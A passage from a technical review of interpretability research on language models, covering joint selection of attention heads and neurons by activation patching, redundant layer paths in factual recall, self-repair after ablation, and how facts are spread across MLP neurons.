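They compared it with three simpler methods. Random selection tries 1,000 sets and keeps the best. Top-k patches each component alone and keeps the S with the largest effects. Greedy selection adds one component at a time, after testing each remaining component together with those already chosen. Greedy selection can detect some interactions, but choosing 40% of the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium takes about 47,000 tests on the whole dataset, compared with 384 for top-k.

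### Results for heads and neurons

For attention heads, the gain from joint selection was usually small. The table gives ℓ after patching 20% of the heads on WinoBias, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns:

| Model | Top-k | Greedy | PGB-CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.111 | 0.116 | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.378 | 0.406 | 0.394 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.531 | – | 0.563 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.090 | – | 0.094 |
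| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.358 | – | 1.007 |

In the GPT-2 models and Qwen, choosing heads by their individual effects gave at least 94% of the joint search's result, as expected if the heads' effects nearly add up. Llama is the exception. On WinoGender, a similar set of 44 sentences, increasing the share of top-ranked heads in Llama from 10% to 40% reduced the effect from 0.450 to 0.366. PGB-CT reached 2.449 with 40% of the heads, but it did worse than top-k with 10%.

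The joint search was also faster in the larger models. For GPT-2 medium on WinoBias, it took about 5 minutes, compared with 8 minutes for top-k and almost 17 hours for greedy selection.

The differences were much larger for MLP neurons, by which Yan and colleagues mean the individual numbers in an MLP layer's output. These are the values of ℓ for GPT-2 small on the profession prompts from Vig and colleagues' study and on 200 facts from CounterFact, with noise added to the embeddings in the second run:

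| Largest share of neurons patched | Professions, top-k | Professions, PGB-CT | CounterFact, top-k | CounterFact, PGB-CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 30 | 48 | 27 | 756 |
| 5% | 85 | 146 | 66 | 1,790 |
| 10% | 127 | 1,320 | 108 | 8,376 |
| 15% | 141 | 8,655 | 197 | 21,156 |

On CounterFact, top-k took 32 hours and PGB-CT about 8 minutes.

Some of the steep growth that Yan and colleagues describe as a surprising non-linearity may be arithmetic, because changes in a ratio multiply, as in Vig and colleagues' results for neurons. A logarithmic scale removes this inflation. On that scale, PGB-CT's result in the last row is less than twice that of top-k on either dataset, instead of 61 or 107 times as large.

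The advantage over top-k is still evidence that single effects are a poor guide to the best set. If the neurons' effects on the logits added up, the neurons with the largest single effects would also make the best set on any one prompt. Interactions between neurons are a likely reason that those neurons don't make the best set. Averaging could also contribute, because a few prompts with very large ratios can dominate the mean.

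On the profession prompts in GPT-2 medium, PGB-CT selected more first-layer neurons than top-k, which favoured later layers. Among the attention heads of GPT-2 small, both PGB-CT and greedy selection favoured the first layer. Looking only at individual effects would therefore underestimate how much the early layers contribute in combination, at least for this task.

When Yan and colleagues searched over heads and individual neurons together, the search selected almost only neurons. They then grouped each layer's neurons into one MLP block and tested LLaMA-13B on prompts such as "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =". The selected components had to make the answer reflect a changed number but not a changed operation. With a limit of ten components, the search selected eight heads in layers 11 to 21 and the MLP blocks of layers 5 and 6.

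### Limits of the joint search

Gradient descent can stop at a good set that isn't the best, and in every comparison on heads, PGB-CT's average effect was equal to or slightly lower than that of greedy selection. When the limit is one component, the best choice is easy to find by testing them all, which Yan and colleagues did for three models on three datasets. PGB-CT matched the best single component in five of the nine cases and came close in a sixth. They report no result for the other three, explaining that the search can have trouble settling on exactly one component.

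Finding the largest effect also differs from explaining the model's normal behaviour. On the profession prompts, PGB-CT produced an effect of 8,655 in GPT-2 small with at most 15% of the neurons, far above the total effect of 112. Yan and colleagues observe that about half of the components increase the measure and half reduce it, so a search for the maximum can keep only those that increase it. The resulting set exaggerates the model's response to the changed word. Explaining the normal response would also require the components that reduce it.

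A set of components chosen for one group of prompts may not work on others, so it needs testing on new ones. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a learned mask to jointly select a fixed number of heads that control whether a model reports the position of a signal that researchers injected into its activations. The selected heads make up between 2.8% and 4.2% of those in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. On trials not used for the selection, patching these heads made the models report positions when there was no signal, and patching in the other direction suppressed reports when there was one.

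## Finding several layer routes to the same fact

Yan and colleagues' search returns one set of components, but a quite different set might work just as well. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (June 2026), Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for such alternatives in factual recall. They asked which layers must process an entity's name before a model can state a fact about it, and whether other layers could do so instead.

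One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which should continue with "German". They treat each layer's attention and MLP together as one step that turns the hidden states at "Angela Merkel" into new ones. Their experiments therefore can't show whether attention or the MLP produces a layer's effect.

### Freezing the name

The first step is to find out when the name needs no more processing. An intervention called lock takes the states at the name after layer l and inserts them at every higher layer. If e stands for the positions of "Angela Merkel", then

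h(e, j) = h(e, l) for every layer j above l

The rest of the prompt runs as usual. The last token, "is", can still attend to the name at every layer, but the name's states no longer change above layer l. Hochman and colleagues look for the lowest layer at which they can lock the name and the model still answers "German", which is layer 9, counting from 0, in their worked example. If they lock the name too early, the model may continue with a word like "The".

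In this prompt, the states at "Merkel" can already depend on "mother tongue", because those words come first. The early layers could therefore compute the answer to this question without collecting everything the model associates with Merkel. Most prompts in the study have this order. In the few where the name comes first, such as "Albert Einstein was born in", the necessary processing ended later in LLaMA but not in Qwen. The sample was too small to conclude much from this difference.

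### Skipping layers with another name

Lock removes layers from the top. To find out which of the remaining layers the model can skip, Hochman and colleagues use a counterfactual prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. The second name must take up the same token positions as the first. Their isolate operation tests a proposed path, such as layers 4 and 8:

- Layer 4 receives the embeddings of "Angela Merkel" directly.
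- Layer 8 receives the output of layer 4.
- At the name's positions, layers 0 to 3 and 5 to 7 receive states from the Bill Gates run.

At the skipped layers, any information that "is" reads from the name is now about Gates. If the model still answers "German", it doesn't need Merkel's states at those layers.

A greedy search builds the path upward from the embeddings. It finds the highest layer that can receive the embeddings directly without changing the answer, adds this layer to the path, and repeats the search from there. In the worked example, the first jump is to layer 4, because jumping to layer 5 changes the answer from "German" to "English". From layer 4, the furthest working jump is to layer 8. Each jump must preserve the answer both with and without a lock at layer 9. The search ends when the model can answer from the last state on the path without further processing of the name.

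Hochman and colleagues call the resulting path minimal, meaning that no layer can be removed from it, but a shorter path may still exist. Suppose the search can jump from the embeddings to either layer 3 or layer 4. From layer 3 it can jump straight to layer 8, but from layer 4 it has to go through layers 5, 6 and 7 to reach layer 8. The greedy search takes the longer first jump, to layer 4, and ends with five layers, although layers 3 and 8 would have been enough.

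The test at each step is also pass-or-fail, and a path passes if "German" is the most likely next token, however far its probability has fallen. This can be a weak requirement, since the most likely token in Arora's noisy Space Needle run had a probability of only 3.3%. It is stricter here because the skipped layers supply information that favours "English".

### Paths for 2,000 facts

The study covers LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model, Hochman and colleagues selected 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly with a single token. They first searched for a primary path, which could not extend beyond the layer found with lock, and then for an alternative path, which could extend to the top of the network. The table gives averages and counts the embedding as a step.

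| | LLaMA, primary | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer where the path ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Steps in the path | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

In LLaMA, the name is usually ready after the first five or six layers. Almost every path contains at least two layers, so a single layer is rarely enough to turn the embedding of a name into a state from which the model can answer. (Qwen's two values of 7.97 are a coincidence. Counting from layer 0 and including the embedding adds two steps, and the average path skips two layers.)

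"Non-contiguous" describes recall well in Qwen, where 78.6% of primary paths skip at least one layer. Only 33.1% of LLaMA's primary paths do so, and they leave out about two layers on average. The rest are unbroken runs from the bottom of the network.

The alternative search found a different path for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. A path counts as different even if it shares some layers with the primary one, but on average the alternative ends nine or ten layers later and makes much larger jumps, which suggests that the two usually differ a lot. A layer in the middle of the network can apparently start from an almost unprocessed name, although it never receives one in an ordinary run.

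Models use somewhat different layers for different kinds of facts. In some cases, broad questions, such as which continent a place is on, need fewer layers than specific ones, such as where a company has its headquarters. But the ranking of fact types by how many layers they need differs between the two models, and between primary and alternative paths in the same model, so specificity can't be the main reason for a long path.

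### What happens along a path

If the layers on a path only built up a finished description of Merkel, the last state should be enough for the other tokens. Hochman and colleagues tested this with four more interventions on the name. The table shows how often the model failed to give the correct answer after each one.

| Intervention | LLaMA, primary | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
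|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates's states at every layer above the path | 99.5% | 95.0% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Merkel's final state above the path, Gates's states below | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |
| Merkel's final state above the path and at each layer on it, Gates's states at skipped layers | 34.5% | 48.3% | 53.2% | 64.6% |
| Merkel's final state at every layer | 37.0% | 62.0% | 62.7% | 78.7% |

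Hochman and colleagues conclude from the first row that the model strictly needs the final state. But besides removing that state, the intervention exposes later tokens to Bill Gates, at about 26 of the 32 layers in LLaMA. We would therefore expect the answer "English" even if a weaker route to "German" still worked. Blocking attention to the name in the layers above the path would be a cleaner test.

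The second row is more informative. With the path's own states in place, the model answers correctly because the search accepts only paths that pass this test. Replacing those states with Gates's, while keeping the final one, breaks 44.5% of the facts in LLaMA. For these facts, the tokens after the name must depend on something they read before the final state was ready. Part of the damage may come from what they read about Gates, but in the last row Gates is absent and the model still fails on 37.0% of the facts, which suggests that interference isn't the whole explanation. That intervention also has a problem, because it feeds a finished state to early layers that normally receive a raw one.

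A layer on the path can contribute in two ways. It can transform the name's state for the next layer on the path, or its attention can carry information about the name to later tokens. To separate these, Hochman and colleagues give a layer Gates's states as input but restore its normal output at the name. The next layer on the path then receives its normal input at the name, while attention in this layer carries information about Gates to later tokens. If the answer stays the same, the layer only needs to transform the name's state.

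In LLaMA, 50.1% of primary paths and 80.6% of alternative paths have at least one layer that also needs to pass information to later tokens. In Qwen, the figures are 63.8% and 82.4%. These paths are also longer. Among LLaMA's primary paths, they average 7.4 steps, compared with 4.4 for the rest.

This complicates the three-step account, in which the model enriches the subject before extracting an attribute from it. For about half of the facts in LLaMA, some necessary reading happens while the subject is still being enriched. In about 15% of all paths, it happens at layer 0, where Hochman and colleagues did not expect the answer to exist yet. Attention may copy the name itself to a later token, where higher layers do part of the lookup.

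### A second route under artificial conditions

To check for further routes, Hochman and colleagues joined the start of a primary path to the end of the alternative path for the same fact. At least one hybrid worked for 35.4% of prompts in LLaMA and 32.8% in Qwen. Sometimes one layer in the primary path had the same function as several in the alternative path. For about two thirds of prompts, no hybrid worked, so the parts are often not interchangeable.

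The greedy search probably misses many other routes. It also uses only two upper limits, the layer found with lock and the top of the network, and limits in between might lead to more routes. Hochman and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a lower bound on the number of routes an intervention can open.

The layers these routes use depend on the intervention. In a second version of the search, the skipped layers received the latest state on the path instead of Gates's. The number of steps hardly changed. Primary paths in LLaMA averaged 5.88 steps instead of 5.91, and alternative paths 8.99 instead of 9.47. But LLaMA's alternative paths now ended at layer 17.73 on average, up from 13.93, and Qwen's at 20.87, up from 18.06. Layers 27 to 30 each appeared in 9% to 15% of LLaMA's alternative paths, up from 1% to 3%. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the false information about Gates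 forces the model to compute the answer early enough to outweigh it, and that without this information the search can find paths that compute the answer later.

The end of a primary path stayed almost the same in both versions, but this is weak evidence of stability because lock had already set an upper limit. The layer numbers for the alternative paths describe how late the model can still recover a fact under one particular kind of interference, not where a second copy of the fact is stored.

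The largest uncertainty is whether the model uses these routes when nobody intervenes. Hochman and colleagues leave open the possibility that the routes are remnants of training with no role in an ordinary run. Their lock experiment shows that the model usually doesn't need the deeper layers at the name's positions, since it still gives the answer when the name's state stops changing after layer 4 or 5. Those layers can take over when the early ones receive the wrong name, but this is little evidence of how often the model relies on them otherwise.

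### Self-repair after damage

Researchers had already seen models compensate for lost components. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured the same kind of behaviour in factual recall, using a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla and 1,209 CounterFact prompts. McGrath and colleagues intervened at the last token of the prompt, whereas Hochman and colleagues intervened at the name.

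They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The first is the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, calculated by projecting the layer's output onto the vocabulary. The second is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with outputs from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. It should usually be at least as large, because replacing a layer's output can also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

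The later layers had changed their contributions. When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18 on an example prompt, attention layer 20 raised the answer's logit by more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Many late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less after a layer that raised it was removed.

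As an invented example, suppose an attention layer adds 3.0 to the logit of "German". Removing that layer makes a later attention layer add 1.2 more than usual and the late MLP layers subtract 0.9 less. The logit falls by 3.0 − 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.9, so the later layers offset 70% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues found roughly this much compensation in the middle layers. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost contribution explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response.

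Only the first kind of response looks like a backup for the removed layer. An MLP layer that suppresses the leading answer will suppress it less when its lead shrinks, whatever the fact is, so this response doesn't require a second copy of the fact. At layer 23, nearly all of the response came from these MLP layers. The 70% figure therefore measures how well the output withstands damage, not the share of facts that the model stores twice.

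Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 learned backups because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot explain its self-repair. McGrath and colleagues speculate that ordinary training sometimes breaks a component by accident, which would favour networks that can do without it. If so, self-repair could be useful during training and unused afterwards. Hochman and colleagues suspect something similar of their alternative paths.

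Self-repair also makes it harder to identify the component responsible for an answer. In the example, layer 18 contributes to the output of the intact model, but removing it mainly shows how well layer 20 and the MLP layers compensate. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility belongs to the layer that normally contributes or to those that compensate when it is removed, and they leave the question open.

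### One fact across many neurons

Redundancy between layers does not show how a fact is divided up within them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) studied this at the level of single MLP neurons. A neuron here is one entry of the vector k from ROME's equations. When active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector, its column of W, to the hidden state.

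Many earlier studies described a neuron by the inputs that activate it, which often have nothing obvious in common. Shone and Dunlap also looked at what the neuron adds to the output. They tested their descriptions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would help a deeper layer stand in for an earlier one.

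Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed across many neurons but still interpretable.

In one of their examples, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron contributes to both answers without containing either fact. The facts are distinguished by the conditions that activate the neuron, which depend on its input weights and on everything the lower layers have computed. Changing the neuron's output vector to correct the answer about the Gospel would also affect the answer about the tool.

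"Related" is a loose standard, as it was for the attributes rate of Geva and colleagues. A neuron that promotes German words would be related to Merkel's mother tongue, but also to that of every other German speaker. The labels also depend on the tool that produces them. Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that this method averages Jacobians, which are tables of how fast one set of numbers changes with another, over many token positions. Some positions are so noisy that they corrupt the average, and an improved version works mostly by discarding them.

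Two other studies from the same month estimated how many neurons matter at once. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few specialised MLP blocks. The loss rose by only 2.9%. Even a small share of a model's neurons can be a large number, however. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts cover everything the model does at a token, including grammar and context, so the number involved in a single fact should be much lower.

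A distributed fact is also hard to delete. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Holmov and colleagues similarly found that the original answers survived ROME edits. But a hidden fact may have only one copy, since suppressing that copy's output would hide the fact equally well.

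### What a second route does to a location

Suppose a trace of the Merkel prompt peaks at layer 4, and the model can also reach "German" through deeper layers. This is the OR circuit on the scale of whole layers. The trace would correctly show that the ordinary run depends on layer 4, but it wouldn't show that the model needs layer 4 to answer, or that erasing Merkel's mother tongue from that layer's weights would erase it from the model.

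Hochman and colleagues go further and call it simplistic and misleading to think of facts as stored in specific MLP layers. Their evidence is much stronger against the claim that one particular layer holds a fact than against what Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022. Meng and colleagues had proposed that the contributions of several MLP layers add up, so the need for more than one layer doesn't contradict them. They had even suggested that any of the middle layers could store a given fact.

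Two routes to a fact also don't imply that the model stores it twice. Lock and isolate act only at "Angela Merkel", and every layer at the last token, "is", runs as usual. Both routes might only establish who the person is, while the weights that link Merkel to German act at the last token. Geva and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 XL whose weights appear to contain such links.

Hochman and colleagues have some evidence against this reading. They inserted states from each path into a separate prompt that lists names with short descriptions, and checked whether the model wrote the full name. It did so for at least one state in only 12.9% of LLaMA's primary paths and 9.1% of Qwen's, which suggests that the model can recall a fact without first forming a recognisable identity. But a state might identify Merkel in a form that this prompt doesn't reveal. A more direct test would use the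 path for one fact to recall other facts about the same person. If the path only identifies Merkel, it should also work for her place of birth.

Hase and colleagues had found that the strength of a fact's trace barely predicts where an edit will work. To explain this, Hochman and colleagues suggest that recalling a fact requires several transformations of the name's state, and that an edit succeeds by changing one of these transformations, which may not be where the knowledge is stored. They did no editing experiments, so this is a conjecture.

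This account explains why an edit could work away from the traced layer, but it also implies that layers the fact's path skips or doesn't reach should be poor places to edit. Hase and colleagues tested ROME edits at nine layers of GPT-J, and the edits worked almost equally well at eight of them. GPT-J may have longer paths than LLaMA, but it would be surprising if nearly every tested layer were a necessary stage for nearly every fact.

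Redundancy alone would make edits harder, because an unedited route could still supply the old answer, so it doesn't explain why ROME works. The simplest explanation is still that the optimized value is strong enough to outweigh what the other routes add. To compare this explanation with Hochman and colleagues' account, researchers could find the path for each fact in LLaMA, then edit the fact once at a layer on the path and once at a nearby skipped layer. They would limit the size of the change so that an edit can't succeed just because it is large. If Hochman and colleagues are right, edits on the path should work better.
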